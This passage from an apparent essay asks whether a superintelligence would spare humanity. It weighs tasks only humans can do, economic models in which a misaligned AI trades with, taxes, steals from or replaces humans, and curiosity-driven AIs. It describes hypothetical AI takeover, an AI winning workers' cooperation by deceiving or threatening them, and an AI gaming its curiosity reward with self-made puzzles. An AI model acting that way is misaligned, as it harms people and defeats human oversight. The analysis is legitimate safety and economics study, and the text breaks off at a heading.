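A machine could not give someone else's consent even if the rules changed. A superintelligence might predict, more reliably than a patient's husband could, that she would agree to an operation. But if she is awake and nobody has asked her, she hasn't consented. She could appoint a person, or perhaps even a machine, to decide for her, but that authority would still come from her.

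Testimony is similar. A superintelligence might work out from letters and brain scans what an old soldier felt during a battle, and its account might be more accurate than his, since his memory has faded. But it would be giving evidence about his feelings, as a historian does, and only he can report them as his own.

Being someone's mother depends partly on what a woman does and partly on history. A machine could feed, comfort and teach a child. If bringing up a child is enough to make someone a mother, as adoption suggests, perhaps a machine could become one. But it couldn't become the woman who gave birth to a particular man in 1990.

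These last three examples don't show that humans as a group have a special ability, because no other human can give that patient's consent, report that soldier's fear or be that man's birth mother either. And if a superintelligence had feelings, no human could report them on its behalf.

With objects, we can separate the product from the performance of making it. Suppose a potter makes a bowl and a machine makes an atom-for-atom copy. The machine has equalled the product, and someone who only wants a bowl for soup can use either one. But a buyer who wants a bowl made by a person also cares about the performance, so the copy doesn't qualify, even if she can't tell the two apart.

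Anyone can invent an exception of this sort by adding "by a human" to the description of a task. A machine can multiply two numbers, but it can't do "a multiplication by a human". Hardly anyone cares about that, because people want only the answer. These exceptions matter only when someone values having a human do the task as well as the result.

### How people react to human and AI labels

Some people do value human authorship. In 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it. In one experiment, described in the online appendix, participants read one of six poems by ChatGPT about impermanence, regret or memory. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT had written the poem and others that "a poet"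 had. Raj told PsyPost that the writing samples were always the same under both labels, so differences in quality can't explain the result. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* gives the average fall in ratings as 6.2%. Ratings seem to fall because people find the writing less authentic.

There are similar results for empathy. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 245 people rated advice labelled as human and 255 rated advice labelled as AI. The human label raised the average quality rating from 3.60 to 3.91, about a quarter of a standard deviation. But advice actually written by a language model scored 4.17 for cognitive empathy (roughly, understanding what someone else feels), while advice written by humans scored 3.50, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The two results use different ratings, so they aren't directly comparable,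 but they suggest that better writing can outweigh an unpopular label.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which AI replies generally seemed more supportive than human ones, but lost this advantage when people believed that an AI had written them. When the labels were accurate, people felt about equally well understood by both. Still, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that some people may want a human to reply even when they think a machine's reply would be better.

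People may say they value human work more than AI work without being willing to pay more for it. Martin Abel, of Bowdoin College, gave 654 people the beginning of a short story, labeled as written by either a human or an AI, and measured how much money or work they would give to read the rest. People rated the story lower when it had the AI label, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work as much for the ending. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

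Without labels, people often can't tell whether a human made something. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them by AI, and guessed which ones humans had made. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and the figure was almost the same whether a human or an AI had made it. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 37% chose an AI picture as their favourite and were happy with it because they believed a human had made it.

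This doesn't show whether people liked a picture because they thought a human had made it, or thought so because they liked it. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) leaves the same question open about Czech poetry. Readers gave poems an average liking score of 2.3 when they thought a human had written them, and 1.0 when they thought an AI had.

An experiment by Porter and Machery, which Chen and colleagues reanalysed, tested how ratings of poems relate to beliefs and labels about who wrote them. It used five poems by well-known poets and five by ChatGPT 3.5. Of the 696 participants, 230 rated each poem without learning who wrote it and then guessed whether the author was human. They rated the AI poems higher on average, but for each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point quality scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think a human had written it.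 The other participants saw an authorship label on every poem. The gap in ratings between poems labelled human and poems labelled AI was about as large as the gap between poems the first group believed were human and poems it believed were AI. However, the human label also named a famous poet, which may raise a rating by itself.

The label effects are real but mostly small, and nobody knows whether they will last as people get used to AI writing. They also depend on humans being the judges. If people prefer bowls made by a person, a superintelligence that wanted their business would have a reason to employ human potters, but only while it had those customers.

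### A race in a grown body

Suppose a superintelligence grows a human body from cells and enters it in the Olympic 100 metres. Officials test the body and find only human tissue. The superintelligence controls the body during the race, and the body finishes first. Has the superintelligence won a human footrace?

That depends partly on whether the runner has a working brain. If she does, and the superintelligence directs her as a coach would, then a biological human has won. The superintelligence grew and trained her, but it didn't win the race, just as a runner's parents and coach don't win hers.

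If the skull contains a radio receiver instead of a brain, the superintelligence did the running. But no human took part, because a biological human has a living brain as well as a living body. The officials made a mistake, just as they would if they let in a convincing robot.

The hardest case is one in which the superintelligence controls all of a runner's muscles while her brain still works. She feels her legs moving and can't stop them. A biological human crosses the line first, but it seems wrong to say that she won, because she didn't control her running. It also seems wrong to say that the superintelligence won, because the race was between humans. The most natural answer is that nobody performed the task.

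The best defense of the claim that a superintelligence would surpass humans at every task is that a footrace tests bodies, no matter who controls them. On that view, the superintelligence won the race, although it still had to make a living human body to use as its equipment.

Growing a body would help with some of the other tasks too. A potter grown in a laboratory, with her own brain, could make bowls that count as human-made. But if an exact copy of the hospital patient were grown and said "I agree", the patient herself would not have consented, because nobody would have asked her.

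### Whether these tasks would protect humans

Only a greyhound can win a greyhound race, which gives people a reason to breed greyhounds only if they enjoy greyhound racing. Similarly, a superintelligence that valued human athletics for its own sake would need human athletes and could not engineer a substitute. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips could let the Olympics end without failing at any of its goals.

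Consent gives humans even less protection, because it matters only while there is someone to ask. A superintelligence that ran a hospital might need its patients' consent because the law required it or because it cared about their wishes. If it had no patients, it would need no consent, and it would not need to create patients to obtain it.

Being unable to have human experiences would not by itself make a superintelligence value them, though some people hope it would value humans for doing what it couldn't. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) suggests that a sentient superintelligence might be unable to reproduce our bodily experience, and would then "covet and value" our capacity to love, to laugh and to enjoy a meal. He presents this as speculation. Even if he is right about what it couldn't reproduce, it might not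 want those experiences. Nobody could reproduce every scratch on an old kitchen table, but that doesn't make anyone want the table. A superintelligence that already valued human experience, however, would have a reason to keep the people who have it.

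## Whether a superintelligence would need human work

A superintelligence that cared nothing for humans would still have a reason to keep them if it gained from their work, and it could gain even if it were better than them at every job. A surgeon may employ a secretary who types more slowly than she does, because each hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend operating. People who expect humans to stay employed often appeal to this principle, called comparative advantage.

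### Comparative advantage

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, 26 hours | 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, 50 hours |
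| With trade | 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, 25 hours | 45 hot dogs and no buns, 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia sends 30 buns to Sylvania and gets 15 hot dogs in return. People in both countries eat the same as before but work less.

Both countries gain from trade because they give up different amounts of one food to make the other. In the time Freedonia takes to make one hot dog, it could make 2.25 buns. Sylvania is slower at making hot dogs, but it gives up only 1.5 buns for each one, so both sides gain if Sylvania trades hot dogs to Freedonia for two buns each. Two parties can always gain this way unless one is better at everything by exactly the same factor.

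If we replace Freedonia with a superintelligence and Sylvania with humanity, it seems that the superintelligence should want to trade with us, no matter how slow we are.

### What the sums leave out

The hot-dog calculation compares trading with not trading, but leaves out the possibility that Freedonia takes Sylvania's land. Suppose, to extend the example, that an hour's work takes the same amount of food in both countries. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. But the food that supports Sylvania's 50 hours of work could support 50 hours of Freedonian work instead, almost enough to make the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns twice. Unless conquest takes a lot of resources, Freedonia does better by replacing the Sylvanians than by trading with them.

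Yudkowsky argues that the arithmetic of trade rests on an unstated premise that everyone's labour will continue to exist. Europeans could have gained from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but that doesn't mean they would have gained more from it than from taking the land.

The usual example is horses, which still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor car arrived, yet their numbers fell steeply. The economist Noah Smith, who defends the optimistic view in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026), concedes the point. He says horses needed urban land for stables and people's time to look after them, and their owners could make more money by using that land and time for something else. He doesn't blame the price of hay, since calories were getting cheaper.

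Unlike horses, though, humans can own property, vote, sue and go on strike, so our position would resemble theirs only if a superintelligence could ignore our property and our governments.

### A ceiling on wages

A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine could do a person's daily work for 0.1 kWh. If such machines were plentiful, no buyer would need to pay a person more than the price of 0.1 kWh for a day's work, which is enough energy to keep them alive for one hour. The person would still have a comparative advantage in something, but couldn't live on what it earned.

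Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), an essay by Matthew Barnett, explains why the usual floor under wages would disappear. When all workers are human, wages below subsistence eventually kill some of them, and the labour shortage pushes wages back up. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can replace people in all work, can fill that shortage, wages need only cover the machines' upkeep.

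The conclusion depends on the machine using less energy than the worker. If the machine needed 5 kWh a day, a human could ask for up to 5 kWh a day in payment for the same work and survive. Some of today's computers use far more power than a brain, but Barnett gives a reason to expect that to change. Humans did not evolve to do modern jobs, so even a machine whose hardware was no more energy-efficient than a body would get more work done per unit of energy if it never tired or lost concentration.

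The 0.1 kWh figure also leaves out the cost of the machine itself. If machines are scarce and all have valuable work elsewhere, hiring one could cost far more than running it, and most of the optimistic case depends on this.

### When humans might be the efficient choice

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humans are almost never the most efficient solution applies to more than paid work. In Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Soares words it more carefully: "happy, healthy, flourishing people" are not the most efficient solution. The adjectives matter because an agent might find people useful without finding it useful to treat them well. Battery farmers, for example, need hens but keep them in cramped cages because that makes eggs cheaper to produce.

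The claim is most plausible for a designer starting from nothing, who would not choose a worker that takes 18 years to grow and sleeps for a third of its life. But humans already exist and their replacements do not, so a superintelligence's decision would be more like whether to replace an old car that still runs. Suppose the machine that runs on 0.1 kWh a day takes 500 kWh to build. It saves 2.3 kWh a day, so it would recover that energy in about 217 days. If it took 50 million kWh to build, it would need about 60,000 years. The claim can therefore be false while machines take a lot of energy to build and become true as they take less.

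Soares applies the same reasoning to cows in *But why would the AI kill us?*. One big reason people keep cows, he says, is that nobody yet knows how to turn the materials in a cow into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow good meat, the number of cows may fall as the number of horses did. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with humans once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

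The efficiency claim also fails if the superintelligence wants something that only humans can provide, such as a human footrace.

### Whether scarce computing power would leave work for people

Smith grants that AI may become better than humans at every task. He argues that AI needs computing power and humans don't, so a shortage of computing power limits AI but not humans. Suppose the same computing power could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, and a human doctor could provide an appointment worth $200. The AI is the better doctor, but using it for the appointment means giving up $2,000 of engineering. It makes more sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient.

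Many people reply that computing power will become extremely cheap, but Smith thinks they have misunderstood him. He argues that as AI becomes more abundant, society gets richer and spends more, which raises the value of AI's best uses. As long as computing power is limited at all, someone has to choose where to use it, and the least valuable jobs may be left to people. A society rich enough might consider $2,000 an ordinary price for an appointment with a human doctor.

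He is right that cheap computing doesn't make opportunity costs disappear. But they protect a job only if they stay higher than the value AI would add by doing it. In his example, replacing the human doctor with an AI adds $800 to the value of the appointment. If the next batch of computing power would produce less than $800 in engineering, and the human doctor has no other work, replacing her is profitable. So people keep their jobs only if valuable new uses for AI appear about as fast as new computers do.

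High prices for computing also give people a reason to build more computers, which need energy and land that humans also need. Smith accepts that this could be disastrous. If anyone could easily turn energy into computing power, it might be profitable to let people starve and run more AI. He doubts it will be that easy. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chip production expensive.

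When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith said that readers could treat it as a case for limiting data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy that people need. That policy is sensible for a government that controls its AI companies, but it would not restrain a superintelligence that could ignore the government. Smith himself worries that AI might demand ownership of its own means of production.

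### Wages in growth models

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens to wages if AGI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. He measures the two kinds of labour in the same units:

*X = L + Q/α*

Here *X* is the amount of a given kind of work done, *L* is the human labour used, *Q* is the computing power used, and *α* is the computing power needed to match one unit of human labour. The equation also covers physical work if *Q* includes the energy that robots use.

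He then divides work into "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, and "supplementary" work, which might include live performance and hospitality. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, but it needs more bottleneck work to keep growing unless the price of that work rises without limit.

Restrepo explains why comparative advantage wouldn't leave bottleneck work to humans in the long run. If machines did all the engineering and humans ran all the power stations, engineering would expand with the supply of computers, while the output of the power stations would stay limited by the number of people. Extra engineering would become less useful and extra electricity more valuable, until it became profitable to use machines in the power stations too. People could still work there, but the economy would no longer depend on them.

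Their wages would not fall to zero, because every hour they worked would free some computing power for other uses. Restrepo finds that a worker's wage approaches

*W = A × CEU*

where *A* is the output from one more unit of computing power, and *CEU* is the computing power needed to replace her at the most computationally demanding thing she can do. People in supplementary jobs that nobody automates earn less than this, because otherwise it would pay to automate them. Since *A* settles at a constant, wages stop growing even though the economy doesn't.

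The share of income that goes to workers shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that civilisation might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. At the higher figure for the brain, ten billion people would supply about 10²⁸ calculations a second, or one part in 10²⁶ of that total. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

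*Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, connects Restrepo's paper to the old question of whether an AGI would trade with humans even if we were like ants to it. Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because otherwise a group of workers could fence off an area, work there without AGI and produce as much as before.

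The fence works only if the workers have enough land and energy inside it. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if the economy needs other scarce resources, though he expects AGI to help expand their supply. In *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) suggest that rare earth minerals, for example, could remain scarce. They also question whether workers would be paid what their work is worth if the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics.

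Barnett reaches a gloomier conclusion by including land in the model:

*Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ*, with *a + b + c* = 1

Now *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is human and AI labour combined, *K* is capital such as factories, and *W* is land, which is fixed. If labour and capital both grow *n*-fold and technology stays the same, wages are multiplied by *n*⁻ᶜ. If *c* is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in AI workers and factories halves wages, and a millionfold increase cuts them to a quarter of their original level.

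Better technology can make up for this, and Barnett thinks it might do so for many years, but it can't improve forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. These are personal judgements, not results of the model, but his argument that technology has limits is a good reason to doubt that wages would stay high indefinitely.

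### Living on property instead of wages

Low wages wouldn't starve people who had other income. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), a post on the AI company Mechanize's blog, argues that full automation could make most people much better off even as wages collapsed, because people also have income from investments. Someone who owned a small part of a vastly richer economy could live very well without working.

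The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009). He compares living among robots far more capable than us to retiring to a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the locals respect their property. If the robots kept the peace with us using the same law they used among themselves, he argues, humans could live comfortably on their savings.

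Hanson doesn't think the robots would need to share our values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he points out that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act very differently.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that under present law, humans and AIs are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each does best by destroying or permanently disempowering it, even though the conflict would harm both. With these rights, humans and AIs could make many small trades that benefit both sides, and an AI that attacked us would lose future trades.

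This gives AIs a good reason to keep the peace while they gain from trading with us and our courts still matter. Hanson's argument is supposed to work even after we have little to trade. A superintelligence might still respect our property if violating our legal rights made it harder to rely on the law in its dealings with other superintelligences. But the law could protect their property without protecting ours. European settlers took land from Native Americans while enforcing property rights among themselves, and they could still rely on their own titles.

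### When a stronger party trades, taxes or steals

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks how a superintelligence would treat humans if no law could protect them. The AI in his model gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc, and humans own the zinc.

He begins with a case in which humans can still punish the AI, for instance by limiting its electricity. The AI will buy the zinc if it expects to be punished for stealing it, and will steal it otherwise. Humans will punish the AI only if doing so leaves them better off than letting the theft go.

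Next Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it rivals of equal strength. Humans can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. If the AI takes everything, it gets a large amount once and much less afterwards, because people leave. If it only skims some of the zinc, they stay. Let *S* be what the AI gets from taking everything in the first year, *s* what it gets in each later year, and *T* what it gets every year from taking a moderate amount. The AI discounts the future by a factor *δ* between 0 and 1, so a *δ* near 1 means that it is patient. It chooses moderation if

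*δ(S − s) ≥ S − T*

With invented values of 100 for *S*, 40 for *T* and 10 for *s*, it takes a moderate amount if *δ* is at least two-thirds.

The same inequality applies when humans have nowhere to go. An AI with no rivals still loses future zinc if it takes so much that people stop producing it. A patient AI would therefore tax them, as a sensible dictator would, and leave them enough to make further work worthwhile. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient because software has no natural lifespan. He warns that some proposals to make AIs safer by giving them short-term goals could backfire. He applies the same argument to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these made the slaves more productive.

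In his last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so humans produce just enough for themselves and leave almost nothing to steal. To get more zinc, the AI has to pay in advance. It does so if the zinc, discounted for the delay, is worth more than what it could gain by ignoring the humans and doing something else. Otherwise, it leaves them alone and they live at subsistence level.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans can't punish the AI, humans can't escape it, and the AI is impatient. On this view, a superintelligence with misaligned goals and overwhelming power would not necessarily destroy us.

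But the AI in the model cannot produce the zinc itself. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, saying that a superintelligence would have better things to do than mundane work. As the hot-dog example showed, comparative advantage gives it a reason to trade with people but not to let them keep the mine.

The AI could also replace the humans with mining machines. It would earn nothing in the first year while it built them, then 50 a year, compared with 40 a year from taxing people. The table gives the total value of each choice, with later years discounted.

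| Patience (*δ*) | Take everything | Tax | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 130 | 160 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | 450 |

Thompson is right that an impatient AI steals and a moderately patient one taxes. But the most patient AI replaces the miners with machines, because it is willing to wait for the machines to produce more than the taxes would. If machines could never produce more than the humans' taxes, patience would protect us, as he claims. His argument therefore depends on whether people remain worth keeping as producers, which the AI's patience doesn't determine.

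Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI in his conclusion. It would have little reason to steal, but it might harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests humans could pay it to stop, and would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But they would need something the AI wanted and couldn't just take, and a self-sufficient AI might want nothing they had.

The model also leaves out any danger from humans. Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival. People left productive enough to tax could still be capable of this. A commenter on his essay replied that having several superintelligent police watch each person would take few resources compared with feeding people. If so, the danger of a rival isn't a strong reason to kill humans, but guarding against it does reduce the profit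 from keeping them.

### The transition and the end state

A superintelligence would need humans at first, because people run the power stations, mines and chip factories that computers depend on. The Spectator notes that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think a new superintelligence would probably need humans.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adapts Restrepo's model to the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking around a cluttered room, often take far more computing power than mathematics does. If automating essential physical work takes enough computing power, humans could keep doing that work for a long time. The paper puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² calculations a second. On the estimates Restrepo cites, that matches between 10,000 and a million human brains, though an AI doesn't need to copy a brain to do a job.

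Neil Thompson and colleagues give other reasons to expect delays. Ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, although chips that run many calculations in parallel kept improving for longer. They also cite a study of visual tasks that computers could already do. It found that employing people for some of this work would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

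A superintelligence might shorten these delays by designing better chips and robots, but it would still need people to build the first of them.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies a different obstacle, the cost of having humans check what AI systems produce. Without enough checking, an economy could produce a lot of work that looks valuable but isn't. This gives people a reason to employ human inspectors. A superintelligence pursuing its own goals would also need to know whether its machines worked, but it wouldn't need humans to check them.

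Wages during the transition are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Restrepo finds that if some essential tasks still can't be automated while everything around them speeds up, the people who do them can earn very high wages. When a machine learns the last of those tasks, their wages drop suddenly to the cost of the computing power that replaces them. Wages can also fall much sooner. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that automation can affect wages dramatically before it reaches every task.

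Henry Thompson's first case, in which humans can punish the AI, fits this period best. People who control the electricity supply can threaten to cut it off, so a superintelligence would have good reason to trade with them and keep its promises. It would have just as good a reason to build machines that could run the power stations. It would need cooperation only from the people who keep its hardware running, and it might get that by paying, deceiving or threatening them.

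The transition would never end if computing power stopped growing before machines could take over the essential physical work. The superintelligence would then still need humans, which would give them some bargaining power, though not necessarily enough for a good life. If machines could eventually mine, build and repair everything they depended on, for less than people need to live on, a superintelligence would have no economic reason to keep human workers.

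## Whether curiosity would keep it interested in humans

A superintelligence with no use for human workers might still want to study humans. Biologists keep colonies of fruit flies to study them, and some people in AI have hoped that a curious superintelligence would keep humanity for a similar reason.

A curious superintelligence might keep only an archive of humanity, with no living people. It might keep a small sample of living humans, as a zoo does, or it might leave a free civilisation in which billions of people run their own affairs. People who find its curiosity comforting usually have the free civilisation in mind, but an agent can learn a lot about something without giving it that much space or freedom.

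### Curiosity as compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped invent a kind of neural network that phones have used for speech recognition, has a theory of curiosity precise enough to program. He explains it in terms of compression in *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. If you can predict the next item in a record, you don't need to store it. For example, if you film a falling apple and work out how it accelerates, you can predict most of the third frame from the first two and store only the details you failed to predict.

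He describes the history of science in the same way. Kepler replaced long lists of planetary positions with the simple rule that planets move in ellipses. Newton's law of gravity covered both planets and falling apples, and Einstein's theory accounted for the remaining errors.

Schmidhuber's agent gets a reward whenever it finds a shorter description of its data. The size of the reward is the amount it saves:

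*interest = old length of the compressed data − new length*

Both lengths refer to the same data and must include the rule the agent uses. Otherwise, the agent could call the whole record a rule and shrink the rest to nothing.

Here is an invented example. An agent watches a road junction and starts with a record 1,000 bits long.

| What the agent learns | Length of the record | Interest |
|---|---|---|
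| Nothing yet | 1,000 bits | none |
| The lights change at regular intervals | 900 bits | 100 |
| Cars stop when the light is red | 600 bits | 300 |
| One bus usually runs late | 590 bits | 10 |

The agent has almost lost interest by the end, although more than half of the original record is still unexplained. If the last 590 bits are noise, such as the exact moment at which each driver brakes, the agent will never shorten them and will learn nothing more from the junction. So the theory predicts that the agent will be bored by things it fully understands, such as a blank wall, and equally bored by things it could never understand, such as the static on an untuned television.

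The rewards of 100, 300 and 10 add up to 410, which is how much the record shrank. A fixed record can never give an agent more total reward than its original length in bits, because it can't shrink below zero. To stay interested, the agent needs new data containing patterns it hasn't learned yet.

Schmidhuber has built simple curious systems since 1990. In his later designs, one network learns to predict what will happen, and another chooses actions and is rewarded for those that produce data the first can learn from. He compares this to babies playing with toys to find out how the world responds. In a related method called PowerPlay, a program chooses its own problems by searching for the easiest one it can't yet solve. However complicated humans are, such a program would study us only when we became the easiest problem left, and would then move on to the next one.

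### Losing interest in humans

Schmidhuber expects superintelligent AIs to treat us in much this way. On the podcast, he predicts that they will at first be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, but will lose interest once they understand them, and that other AIs will then become their most interesting source of information. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he writes that most AIs will be more interested in space, since the Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He doesn't expect humans to play a significant role in spreading intelligence through the universe, and says "that's OK".

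He thinks this lack of interest would make us safer. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says politicians are mostly interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs, so superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in one another. People take little interest in ants and haven't set out to kill them all, and ants still far outnumber us. On the podcast, he calls this "protection through lack of interest".

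But lack of interest protects ants only where nobody wants their land. A builder who finds an anthill on a site will pour concrete over it without any ill will toward ants. Schmidhuber himself expects AIs to need matter and energy for computing, and to transform the solar system with robot factories that build more robot factories. If they also wanted the Earth's materials, or blocked its sunlight, their lack of interest in humans would give them no reason to stop.

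Schmidhuber also doesn't expect every AI to be a scientist. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he predicts that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI, users will give their AIs many different goals that often partly conflict with human ones. Some AIs might then study humans while others pursue goals that require our land.

### Musk's comparison with asteroids

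Elon Musk was more hopeful. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he planned to build "TruthGPT", an AI that would try to understand the universe and would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson to discuss dangers of AI*. The Decoder (2023) reports that he compared this to how humans respect chimpanzees and would not exterminate them.

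He made the argument again in July 2023, when he launched the AI company xAI. TechCentral reports that the company would try to make its AI "maximally curious" instead of explicitly programming morality into it. Musk thought such an AI would be "pro-humanity" because, as Fortune (2023) quotes him, "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". According to CMSWire, he thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

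Musk is probably right that humans are more interesting than asteroids. A geologist could spend a career studying one asteroid, but asteroids don't invent languages or start religions. But a superintelligence wouldn't have to choose between humans and bare rock, because it could turn the same matter into something more interesting than either.

The comparison also covers only two cases, humanity existing and humanity not existing. Even if a superintelligence found humanity more interesting than its absence, it might find eight thousand people, plus whatever it could do with the rest of the planet, more interesting than eight billion people.

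Chimpanzees aren't a reassuring example either. They are among the animals that interest people most, but people have still cleared much of their forest, shut some of them in zoos and experimented on others. The species is now endangered. A superintelligence that wanted only to understand the universe wouldn't clear a forest to farm the land, but it might want the land for laboratories and computers.

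### More interesting things than humans

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be curious. In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that chess programs win without the dedication that human players need. Similarly, a superintelligence could test hypotheses because the results helped it achieve its goals, without a drive to find things out.

Schmidhuber partly agrees. He thinks a general problem solver would discover for itself that exploring is useful, and that humans evolved curiosity because it worked so well. An AI that explored only because exploring was useful would stop studying humans when it no longer needed the findings.

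However, developers can add a reward for curiosity on purpose, as Schmidhuber has done and Musk proposed to do. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with such a drive would find more interesting uses for our matter and energy, just as they think it would find more efficient workers. If it wanted minds to study, it could build some, and humans are very unlikely to be the most fascinating minds possible.

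*Taking the AI's Perspective*, another page of the companion, makes a more specific criticism of Schmidhuber. In its example, an AI's only goal is to find simple explanations for what it observes. The AI could pay humans to produce science and art, which offer more to explain than television static. But it could do far better by building devices that generate complicated data from a simple starting value, called a seed, and then reveal the seed. Yudkowsky raised this objection with Schmidhuber after a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit.

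Schmidhuber's formula shows how well the trick would work. Suppose a device turns a seed into a million bits that look random. The agent can't find a pattern, so it has to store them all. Then the device displays the seed, and the agent can replace the bits with the seed and a short program, perhaps 1,000 bits altogether. Its interest is 999,000 bits, more than 3,000 times what it got from learning that cars stop at red lights. A moment later the device can do the same with a new seed. Schmidhuber gives the similar example of the digits of pi, which look random although a short program computes them all.

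This seems like cheating, since the agent hasn't learned anything about the world outside its own devices. A developer could try to prevent it by not rewarding the agent for puzzles it set itself. The agent might then get another machine to set them, or look for natural processes that offered more bits than people do. Closing each loophole wouldn't make humans the best remaining source of bits. Rewarding only discoveries about humans would, but it would give the agent a final goal about humans, which the argument already treats as an exception.

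Yudkowsky and Soares say Schmidhuber has argued that AIs would by default be fascinated by humans and protective of them. He is less optimistic in his 2017 essay and on the podcast, where he expects the fascination to pass. His prediction that AIs would turn to one another is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's own objection, because both imply that humans wouldn't remain the best source of interesting data.

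They use an experiment on beetles to explain why people get this sort of prediction wrong. In the late 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles in conditions that favoured groups whose populations grew slowly. Some of the beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals that ate larvae, whereas one might have hoped that they would eat less.

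We can't predict how a superintelligence would behave from a beetle experiment, especially since evolution can't plan or understand what anyone wants. But the beetles evolved to meet the experiment's target without moderation, in a way that no person would have chosen. Similarly, an AI that sought simple explanations might have little use for art galleries.

### An archive, a sample or a civilisation

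Even a superintelligence that found humans interesting might not need them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could keep our preserved brains or a digital file instead. That would be enough to answer some questions, just as a historian can use records to learn what people ate in 1990.

But an archive's length limits how much interest an agent can get from it, and the agent can't use it to answer questions about things that nobody measured. Living people have the advantage of producing new data, though this advantage shrinks as the agent learns to predict them. Once it knows how drivers behave at a junction, for example, another day of watching them adds mostly noise.

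A small sample of people would provide much of the new data. Pollsters can estimate a party's support to within about three percentage points by asking 1,000 randomly chosen people, and they need hardly any more in a country of 300 million than in one of 5 million. If a superintelligence wanted to know how humans learn, fall in love or grow old, it would not need to study most of the eight billion people now alive. It would need a larger sample only to study rare conditions, or things that happen only in large groups, such as stock market crashes.

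Brain emulations would suit a superintelligence's experiments even better, because it could pause an emulation, copy it, and put the copies through conversations that differ by a single word. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can emulate a brain, the superintelligence would need living people for its experiments.

A superintelligence's interest in humans might be bad for them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome would probably be horrible if an AI found something like humans the most fascinating thing possible. Animal research makes this easy to believe, because a scientist who is curious about fear has to frighten some animals.

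### Whether history has to run its course

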